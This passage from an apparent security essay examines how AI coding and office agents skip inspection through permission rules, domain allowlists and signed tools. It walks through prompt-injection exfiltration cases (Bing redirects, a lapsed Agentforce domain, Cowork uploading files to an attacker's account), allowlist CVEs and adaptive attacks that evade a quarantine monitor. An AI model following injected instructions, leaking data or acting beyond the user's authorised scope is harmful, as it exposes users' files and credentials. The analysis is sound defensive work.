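A newer test on the same 128 tasks suggests that much of the classifier's own miss rate comes from a lack of information. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, including a November version of Claude Code. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. Across the three agents, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that weren't in the request or any earlier tool output. For example, a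 request to delete old files didn't say that only the user's own files counted.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope and reran the classifier on the same actions. Its miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorized actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% represents 16 misses out of 24. The original run had 13 misses under the same conditions, so small differences in this test mean little. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will write less complete ones.

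These rates cover only actions that reached a checker. Yang and colleagues also had the agents redo all the tasks with the scope stated, and none of the 384 runs ended with a change outside that scope. This result is more relevant to trust shortcuts because it covers all changes, whether or not a checker saw them. An agent that knows the limits of its task is less likely to attempt a dangerous action that would skip inspection.

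### Rules that approve almost anything

Many developers write rules much broader than permission to run a code formatter. A common rule allows every command that starts with the name of an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A developer who approves an interpreter to run one harmless script therefore also approves every other program in that language.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that allowed shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, which it considers practically equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of all users had a very broad rule. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

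If such rules stayed active in auto mode, the classifier would never receive the commands that could do the most damage. Claude Code therefore suspends them when a session enters auto mode and restores them when the session leaves it. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one project's tests, stay active.

Claude Code needs a list of the rules that are too broad to leave in force in auto mode. Anthropic compiled the list from rules it saw in use and acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Many ordinary development tools can start other programs or run code from a file, and an update can add that ability to a tool, so reviewing a list of tool names once is not enough. Claude Code's own Monitor tool, for example, runs its commands through the shell, but until version 2.1.236 auto mode left rules that approved Monitor in force. Anthropic notes in its documentation that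 a rule for the whole tool let those commands skip the classifier.

Narrow rules can also cover too much. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule may let a destructive argument through because whoever wrote it didn't anticipate everything that could follow the approved words. An optional setting mostly prevents this by suspending all shell allow rules in auto mode. Commands that used to run instantly then have to wait for the classifier.

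Matching on a command's wording can also miss commands that should need approval. A developer can require a human decision before any command that begins with certain words, but the rule won't match if the agent adds an option between those words.

The classifier accepts extra exceptions from a user's personal settings and from an organization's administrators, but ignores any in the project folder. Otherwise, a downloaded project could include an exemption for its own attack.

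### Approved names in other coding agents

Public vulnerability records show the same problem in other products. Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside a text editor, came with a default list of commands that it ran without asking once the user had turned on automatic approval. One of them installs a project's packages. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-58374 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, this command also runs scripts that the project can supply. A user who opened a malicious project could therefore run an attacker's code without seeing a prompt. The developers presumably thought of the command as a way to fetch packages when they put it on the list. Version 3.26.0 fixed the flaw.

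In Cursor, another AI code editor, the problem was the environment in which approved commands ran. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* records that some commands built into the shell could run without approval even though they were not on the user's allowlist. They could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read, and so influence what a trusted command did. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to change an approved command's effect without changing its text. Reading the allowlist more carefully would not have helped, because every entry could have been reasonable. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3.

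### What people catch when nothing skips

If no action could skip inspection, either the classifier or a person would have to check every action. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, but most requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic ran with paid testers through a research firm provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

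Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. So 110 got past both, and adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports letting routine actions skip human review.

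The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic ran it and sells Claude Code. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and may have paid less attention than they would at work. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. The commands in the comparison were also "clearly dangerous", whereas most of the classifier's misses in March depended on whether the user had consented.

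The experiment compared the classifier with people, so it supports replacing human prompts with a classifier, but it doesn't show that an action can safely skip both.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

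Independent research supports the point about fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

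In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If so, a standing rule that a user writes after dozens of prompts is poor evidence that they thought about what it covers.

For the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed a manager at Garner Health. The manager had found it tedious to curate lists of approved commands by hand, only to see combined commands rejected. This kind of work leads people to approve the whole interpreter instead.

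### Changes by late 2026

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it was also the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Many people therefore use the exemptions without ever having chosen them.

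The exemptions also have limits that appear in the documentation but not in Anthropic's March article. Edits to certain sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run when a shell starts, go to the classifier even if the files are inside the project folder and a user's rule allows the edits. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder, Claude Code asks the user. Anthropic's servers can now do the classification, and if they return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action so that it can't skip inspection because a check failed.

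In an optional feature called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier inspects the program once before it runs but doesn't inspect the individual calls. Ordinary project files still skip the classifier, including lists of jobs and stored files like those the agent edited in the test by Ji and colleagues.

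## Approved domains in checks on outgoing requests

An agent can leak data just by requesting a web page, because the server receives the full URL and servers commonly log the URLs requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which a prompt injection leads the model to open a URL on the attacker's server that contains a private detail, such as the user's email address. The attacker then reads the detail in the server's log. The attack works regardless of what page comes back, and the user may never notice it, since assistants often load images and link previews in the background.

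Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on an agent that fetches link previews automatically. They hid instructions in page titles and other preview text, then ran the agent 480 times using a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. The attack succeeded about 89% of the time, and the answer the user saw could still look harmless. The latest large models are much harder to attack this way, but when the attack succeeds, the request looks like ordinary browsing.

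The usual defence is a domain allowlist. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach the internet only through a proxy, which is a program that forwards requests. The proxy forwards a request if its host, the part of the address that names the server (docs.google.com, for example), is on the list, and refuses it otherwise. The list limits where the agent's code can send requests, but it is also a trust shortcut, because nothing inspects the contents of requests to approved hosts.

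*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of data theft through prompt injection, counts a destination allowlist among the few robust defences. A filter that searches outgoing text for secrets fails if the attacker gets the model to encode them, but an allowlist doesn't depend on recognising anything in the text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* supports this with an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the attack.

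But a list of destinations is robust only if an attacker can't receive data at any of them.

### What an entry names

An allowlist entry names a host, but the defender needs to know who will receive the data and whether the URL contains a secret. The host identifies the recipient only if one party controls everything on it. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, lists several popular entries that don't meet this condition. Developers approve the npm registry so that agents can install JavaScript packages, but anyone with a free account can publish a package there. Companies approve docs.google.com for their own documents, but the same host also serves forms created by outsiders. Wildcard entries for every subdomain of a cloud provider are even broader, because any customer can get a subdomain.

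A proxy can make sure that a connection goes to the approved host. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents securely, rejects a request to an approved name if that name leads to an internal address or a different host. The paper acknowledges that the agent can still use everything an approved service offers, because the proxy checks only the destination, not the contents.

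These lists can also be long. *Permission Denied* (2026), another paper on testing coding agents, uses a fixed list of 205 entries adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. If each entry independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider receive data, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁵, or about 87%. The 1% is only an illustration and real entries aren't independent, but a long list needs a very low failure rate per entry.

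Some operators write narrower allowlist entries. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reads each request inside the encrypted connection. Its rules can cover the path, the part of the address after the host, and the method, which roughly distinguishes fetching from sending. For machine-learning tasks, the rules allow package and model downloads but block datasets from a public hub. Such rules can stop uploads to an approved host, but an ordinary download request can still leak data through its address unless the rules also restrict the rest of the address.

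### An approved site that redirects

Many websites have addresses that redirect visitors to other sites. ChatGPT used to check links and images with a function called url_safe before displaying them, and the security company Tenable found that addresses on bing.com always passed. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the sites it has indexed. As Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains, any site in Bing's index therefore had an address that ChatGPT treated as safe without checking the final destination.

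ChatGPT checked the link once, before the user's browser loaded it, and the browser then followed the redirect by itself. A proxy that handles every connection doesn't have this weakness, because the redirected request has to pass through it too.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, showed that data could leak through the choice of which fixed Bing links the model loaded, even though nobody can alter those links to include a secret.

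Tenable reported the redirect flaw on December 10, 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day but had not fixed the flaw when Tenable published its advisory. OpenAI documented its answer in January 2026, giving redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites isn't enough and describing a different kind of check.

### An approved domain that lapsed

Agentforce is a platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records in Salesforce. To stop its pages from loading images from untrusted sites, Salesforce used a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends to the browser. Its policy included a list of approved domains, one of which had expired. Researchers at the security company Noma registered it, so the policy now allowed requests to a site they controlled (Willison, 2025).

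The prompt injection came in through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent could put customers' email addresses into the URL of an image on the lapsed domain. The browser applied its rules correctly and loaded the image. Nobody had checked whether the domain had changed owners since Salesforce approved it.

Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on July 28, 2025, and it became public on September 25, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce regained control of the domain. From September 8, it also let its agents send output only to a list of trusted URLs, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

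That fix closed a gap, but it still relies on a list of approved domains. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that each customer's administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need. The sample entry in Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* is all of docs.google.com, one of the hosts PromptArmor warns about. The list also doesn't keep injections out. According to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), researchers later found another way to extract data from Agentforce through a public form, and also from Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies released patches.

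Researchers knew about the danger of lapsed domains before Agentforce. In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to trace the browser policies of 10,000 highly ranked sites over time. They found that attackers could use expired or misspelled domains to get around even lists that looked secure. An operator can catch most lapses automatically, since registries publish expiry dates. The sale of a domain is harder to detect because the registration never lapses.

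### An approved service where outsiders have accounts

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. A proxy lets this code reach only domains on an approved list. Anthropic's API, which programs use to call the company's models and store files, has to be on the list because Cowork can't function without it.

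In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how approving Anthropic's domain could let an attacker steal a user's files. A document in the user's folder contained a prompt injection and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account without asking for the user's approval. The proxy that checked outgoing requests confirmed that the upload was going to Anthropic but did not check whose account would receive it.

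PromptArmor demonstrated this on Haiku, a small Claude model, and carried out a similar theft with the larger Opus 4.5. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the flaw in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. Rehberger had also found a related weakness in ChatGPT's url_safe. In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he reported that url_safe passed two domains, windows.net and apache.org, on which he could read the server logs. He urged OpenAI to publish its list of approved domains.

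Anthropic wrote of the Cowork case, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function the agent can reach there, including uploads to strangers' accounts.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects a key that arrived in a document. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the token both identifies the account and grants access to it. *Who Grades the Agent?* takes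 a similar approach. Its agents never hold a key to the model provider, because a relay adds the key to their requests. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run a model, which prevents an agent from storing files on the provider's servers.

Anthropic could do this because it controls both the virtual machine and the service. The accounting firm doesn't run its file-sharing service, so it would need a proxy that can read the uploads and recognise the firm's own account in them. Some requests may not pass through the proxy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools skip the limits on outgoing traffic, and calls this "documented but easy to miss".

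### How browsers moved away from domain lists

Web developers had encountered the weakness of domain lists years earlier. A CSP is mainly meant to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's own script. In the original design, the browser ran scripts only from domains on the site's list. An agent's list controls outgoing requests rather than incoming scripts, but both kinds of list work only if everything on an approved domain is safe.

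Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, tested that assumption with a Google search index of about 106 billion addresses. They extracted the policies, removed duplicates and kept 26,011 distinct ones. A program then looked for four weaknesses:

- permission to run any script written directly into the page
- no restriction on plug-ins such as Flash
- a wildcard that admitted scripts from any domain
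- an approved domain that hosted something an attacker could use to run a script.

To find unsafe domains, they searched the index for two common features, one of which was a service that returns a script containing text chosen by whoever requests it.

The program could bypass 94.72% of the policies. Domain lists account for only part of that figure, because 84% of the policies allowed scripts written into the page, which defeats the protection whatever is on the list. The 2,437 strict policies are a better test of the lists because they avoided that mistake and the open wildcards. The program could still bypass 51% of them, and 42% approved at least one unsafe domain. The true share is probably higher, since the program searched for only two unsafe features.

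Longer lists of approved domains were less secure. The median policy approved 12 domains, and at that length about 95% of policies could be bypassed. Of the 15 domains that sites most often approved for scripts, 14 hosted something unsafe. The owners of these domains had little reason to remove the unsafe features, which were harmless until another site's policy approved the domain. Narrowing an entry to a particular path didn't reliably help, because browsers stop enforcing the path after a redirect.

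Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the lists with nonces. A nonce is a random, single-use value that the website generates and attaches to each script it approves. The browser runs only scripts with the right value, which an attacker can't guess. The researchers also proposed a setting called strict-dynamic, which lets an approved script load others. The browser then checks whether the site's own code added a script instead of checking the script's domain.

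Browser developers now encourage this approach, for example in Chromium's *Web Mitigation Metrics*, but many sites have not yet adopted it. Report URI (2026), a company that monitors browser policies, examined 170,057 policies in June 2026. It found nonces in 24.7% of them and strict-dynamic in 1.6%, while 46.8% included the setting that allows scripts written into the page. In the 2016 data, fewer than 1% of policies used nonces, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

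### OpenAI's exact-address check

Nonces are hard to adapt for AI agents. A website's developers know which scripts belong on a page, but an agent chooses addresses as it works, often after reading text from strangers. If the agent could attach a nonce to an address, a prompt injection could make it attach one to an attacker's address.

The replacement that OpenAI described in January 2026 checks whether an address was public independently of the user's conversation. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores public pages as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If it is there, the page or image loads. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try a different website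 or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

Suppose a hidden instruction tells the accounting firm's agent to load an image from an address that ends in a client's tax number. That address is almost certainly not in the crawler's index, so the image doesn't load silently, however reputable the domain. An article on an obscure website loads at once if its address is in the index. This is still a trust shortcut, with the index entry as the credential, but the entry is evidence about whether the request leaks data, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Redirects also become less useful to an attacker, since an address fixed in advance has no secret in it to forward.

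OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address when it fetches something. The page may still contain false information or harmful instructions. A user who sees a warning can also open the link anyway, and the data may then leak. OpenAI says that frequent warnings teach people to click through them, so warnings need to be rare. The guarantee also doesn't cover data outside the address. In the Cowork case, the stolen files were in the body of the request, and the address could have been the same for every user.

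Rehberger, who had reported this type of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, reviewed the new check in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He considers it a significant improvement but not a complete solution. An attacker who owns many indexed pages can still get information by tracking which ones the agent opens, a limitation also acknowledged in OpenAI's technical paper on the check. With *N* such pages, each request reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. For 36 pages that is about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter or digit, whereas a single unrestricted address can hold a whole paragraph. The check makes stealing a long document very slow, but a short password could still leak in a few requests.

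Rehberger suggests keeping copies of pages for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. If the attacker has 36 pages, a ban on repeats would limit the leak to about 140 bits per session, or roughly 27 random letters and digits. The ban would do much less against an attacker with thousands of pages.

He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will know about the check and use it. The earlier url_safe function was once missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. A similar gap appears when an agent replies through a messaging app such as Telegram. According to PromptArmor, the app may fetch a preview of any link in the reply, which sends out the address before anyone clicks it. A check on what the agent itself opens would not cover that request.

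### Later changes

By March 2026 OpenAI was calling its mechanism Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the mechanism's purpose more broadly, as detecting when information the assistant learned in a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The mechanism also covers pages opened in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches by its Deep Research tool.

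Other vendors combine several kinds of trust. The workplace assistant Glean can check every link in an answer and keep it if a trusted tool returned it, it is on a trusted domain, or the user supplied it. This catches addresses that the model made up. But because a link has to meet only one of these conditions, a redirect on a trusted domain could still cause harm, as could a stranger's link delivered by a trusted mail tool.

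OpenAI went furthest with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. It announced the setting in February 2026 and was extending it to personal accounts by June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so, according to OpenAI, no live requests leave its controlled network. This should also prevent the agent from leaking data through its choice of public pages, because the attacker's server never learns which page the agent read. Willison (2026) wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me".

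According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, current in December 2026, the setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and search results may be out of date. Connected apps can still leak data. OpenAI advises administrators of company workspaces to let an app write data only if they are confident that no attacker could see the result. They again need to know who receives the data to judge this. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where users and administrators can still set rules for each domain, as PromptArmor's guide shows.

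## Signed tools and signed tool outputs

Approving a single tool, especially one its maker has signed, seems narrower and safer than approving a domain, which covers everything that anyone can do there. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's application connects to it.

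Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's July 2026 specification, describes how a language model uses a server's tools through a client. The client first asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. The model uses these details to choose a tool. The client then sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns a result, often plain text, which the client passes to the model.

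The model therefore reads text from the server both before and after the call, and either text can contain a prompt injection. The specification lists no signature field for tools. It lets a server attach annotations that describe how its tools behave, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

That exception can create a trust shortcut. According to the maintainers' blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), if a trusted server marks a tool as read-only, a client might run it without asking the user. The server applies this mark itself, and the tool may do more than read. Most clients also trust any server the user has installed. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable".

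### Four places for a signature

A signature would at least show who made the statement. But a developer can sign four different things, and each signature proves something different.

| Signed item | What a valid signature proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The key holder approved exactly this description | The tool may do something else, or the description may contain an injection |
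| Code | The key holder released exactly this code | The code may be harmful, or a remote server may run different code |
| Call | The key holder sent this call with these arguments | An injection may have caused the call |
| Output | The key holder's server returned exactly this result | The result may contain a stranger's instructions |

The "key holder" here is anyone who can use the key, including a thief.

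Signatures on the description and the code can show that both came from the same publisher, but not that the description is accurate. A signed call is mainly useful to the server, which can reject unknown callers, and to anyone who later investigates an incident. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a system for a shared research computer that logs an agent's actions, signs the log and compares it with limits set for the task. This can expose an agent that has valid credentials but has started following an attacker's instructions. In their tests, checking against the limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised that to 100%.

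A tool's signature still verifies when the output contains a hidden instruction, as with the search tool described earlier, so signing the output protects the model less than it seems to. A mail tool that is working correctly doesn't rewrite messages, so it will sign a hostile email and deliver it unchanged. Signing also makes defense harder, because a filter that removed the instruction would invalidate the signature.

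The agent can't ignore what tools return. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result contains the file identifier the agent needs, but it may also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. A signature on the result would cover both the identifier and the request. The paper's defence treats tool definitions as trusted but everything the tools return as untrusted.

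Output signatures are still useful against tampering on the way to the agent and against impostors. An MCP server can give itself the same name as another server, and a signature would let the agent tell the two apart.

### WebMCP-Phalanx and its three tiers

WebMCP is a draft standard that lets a web page offer tools, such as a shop's checkout, to a visitor's agent. A page often runs scripts from several companies, for example the shop, an advertising network and an analytics service. The browser treats them as one party because they share the page's origin. Under the draft, any of these scripts can register a tool, remove another script's tool or replace it with its own.

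Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, proposed in August that the browser issue ownership credentials. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives it a token that no script can forge, and only a script with that token can change or remove the tool. The browser also gives each tool one of three labels:

- Green tools have a valid credential and behave as they declared. They pass directly to the privileged agent, the model that can call tools.
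- Yellow tools have a valid credential but declare that they change something, so they get a light check of their text.
- Red tools have no valid credential, or the browser has caught them breaking their declaration, for instance when a read-only tool sends data out. The system quarantines or blocks them, and may ask the user.

A second model, the quarantine agent, can't call any tools. It reads the descriptions and results of suspicious tools before the privileged agent sees them. The green label is a trust shortcut because it lets a tool skip this inspection.

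The credentials worked as designed. Attempts to remove or overwrite another script's tools succeeded in all 20 runs without credentials and in none of the 20 runs with them.

Lee and colleagues then tested a different attack, in which a hostile script registers its own tool and puts an injection in the tool's description or in a later result. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data. The browser recorded violations in these tests but did not block them, so the success counts are upper bounds.

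| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels alone | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Rules that strip out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Content inspection by the quarantine agent | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Labels alone made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues say the labels caused the rise from 69 to 71 by marking malicious tools as trusted, which misled the agent. That is plausible, but a difference of two runs is too small to show it. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four runs between two sets of 80 at these success rates. For attacks through results, the count fell from 42 to 38, which is also within the range of chance.

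### Why every script earned the label

The system judged a tool's origin by checking whether the tool had a valid credential. But the browser issues a credential to every script that registers a tool, so the attacker's tool passed as easily as the shop's. The credential shows only that whoever changes a tool holds the token issued when the tool was registered, not who wrote the script or whether the shop trusts it. In the earlier formula, *c* was 1 because every attacker held the credential.

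Lee and colleagues recommend two additions to the standard, neither of which they tested. The browser would record which script registered each tool, and the site would declare which scripts it trusts, since a shop that loads an advertising script may not trust that script with its customers' agents.

Even a label that identified the right company would not cover the tool's output. The browser assigns the label at registration, before the tool has returned anything, and that output may depend on an email or web page that doesn't exist yet. In this design, the browser can downgrade a tool that misbehaves, but only after the tool has acted.

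The returned text can also outlast the tool. In another experiment, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the browser removed the tool when the user moved to another page. The attack still succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 80% with no defence, because the instruction remained in the agent's conversation history. The attack stopped working when the full system also withdrew the labels on text the tool had already returned. Revoking a tool's credential therefore isn't enough if the agent still trusts the tool's earlier output.

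Content inspection gave much better results, apparently with little loss in task completion. With inspection, the agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, compared with 61 of 80 without an attack, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the quarantine agent stopped all 80 injected descriptions, so it must have read tools with valid credentials. Under the design as described, a malicious tool that declared itself read-only would presumably have earned a green label, which would have sent it straight to the privileged agent.

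Two attacks got past the inspection because the agent called a malicious tool based on its name before the inspection had finished. The simpler rules, which stripped out tool descriptions, were also vulnerable to misleading names. They stopped every attack when the tool's name had nothing to do with the task, but 70% of attacks succeeded when the name suggested an essential step.

Lee and colleagues then gave an attacker the quarantine agent's instructions and let it see which attempts worked. The attacker got 15 of 16 injected descriptions past the inspection by moving the lure from the description into the tool's name, with a median of one rewrite. The 0 of 80 result therefore applies only to fixed attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest holding back every call until the system has checked everything the agent can see about the tools, including their names, but they haven't tested this.

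### Approvals that outlast a change

A WebMCP tool usually disappears when the user leaves the page. Coding agents may keep using a tool for months after a developer approves it, and the tool can change in that time.

Cursor, the code editor whose allowlist flaw came up earlier, reads its MCP connections from a configuration file, which colleagues may share within a project. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records that in versions up to 1.2.4, an attacker could put a malicious command in place of a connection the user had approved, and Cursor would run it without asking again. The attacker needed permission to edit either the shared project or files on the user's computer. The Hacker News (2025), citing the security company Check Point, reported that the flaw arose because the configuration could change after the user approved it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

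A client can avoid this by tying each approval to a hash, a short string computed from the exact contents of a file. If anyone edits the file, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses. But a hash of the configuration covers only the configuration, which may contain little more than a server's address. MCP allows the server's tools to change. The server is supposed to notify clients that have subscribed to these changes, but a malicious server can fail to send the notification.

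The client can also hash the tool definitions each time it fetches the list. This catches a rewritten description, but not a change to the tool's code when the description stays the same. The client can hash the code too if the tool runs on the developer's own computer, but not if it runs on a remote server, where the client has no access to the code. The specification also lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, so an administrator may review a list that differs from the one an employee's agent receives.

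Legitimate tools also change often, and a new prompt for every corrected typo would add to users' approval fatigue. Users would see fewer prompts if the system sent each changed definition to deep inspection and asked them only when the inspection found a problem. Deep inspection would then run only when a definition changes, and the approval would still cover exactly what a person or the inspection had examined.

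### Malicious packages with valid attestations

Many developers trust a tool's publisher and accept updates automatically instead of approving each version. Agent tools often come as packages from a public registry such as npm. A package can have a build attestation, which is a signed statement of the source repository and build system that produced it. This works well against impostors, who can't produce an attestation from a repository they don't control.

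Signed build attestations did not help when attackers took over the build itself. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. This took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages carried valid attestations that named the correct repository and release process. SLSA (2026), a project that maintains a standard for build attestations, describes these attestations as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

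Two weaknesses in the build system let the attackers' code into the official release process. A misconfigured workflow ran an outside contributor's code with the project's own permissions, and the release process reused stored files that this code could alter. The code could then use the identity that npm accepted as TanStack's, so the attackers didn't need to forge anything. Every statement in the attestations was true, but they didn't cover whether TanStack's developers had intended to release the code.

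Some reports overstated what the attestations guaranteed. SC Media, for example, described them as Build Level 3 under the SLSA standard. The SLSA project says npm's attestations reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to stop builds from affecting each other and to keep signing secrets out of their reach. The project argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. It has an interest in defending its standard, but the TanStack build did break those isolation rules.

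A customer who checked for the right repository, builder and release process would also have accepted the packages. New packages had appeared even though both release runs had failed, which was the useful warning, and it was outside the attestations. According to SLSA, an alert for that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes.

Better isolation wouldn't help if the malicious code were already in the source. On June 1, 2026, an attack on Red Hat's packages became public. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that someone had used a compromised GitHub account to insert malicious code. According to the security company Corgea, the attacker then released the packages through npm's trusted publishing system, with provenance metadata attached. A perfectly isolated build would have packaged the same code. The blog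 Adventures in Nodeland makes a similar point about Axios, another JavaScript library. Its maintainer had lost control of an account, but provenance metadata would still have listed the maintainer.

The TanStack attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it also reached two OpenAI employees' computers. Those employees had access to code repositories containing the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had signed malicious software with the certificates but replaced them as a precaution.

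OpenAI announced this on May 13 and scheduled full revocation for June 12. Immediate revocation could have stopped macOS users from installing or first opening genuine apps signed with the old certificate. Until then, OpenAI worked with platform providers to block new notarizations, the approvals that macOS checks for before opening a downloaded app. A fake app signed with the old certificate would therefore have failed a second check. An operator relying only on the signature would have had to choose between accepting possible forgeries for a month and locking out legitimate users.

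OpenAI was also introducing a minimum release age, a setting that refuses package versions published too recently. The two computers did not yet have the new configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The setting applies no matter who signed the package and gives other people time to discover a malicious release, but it can also delay an urgent security fix unless the operator makes an exception.

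### A signature that restricts

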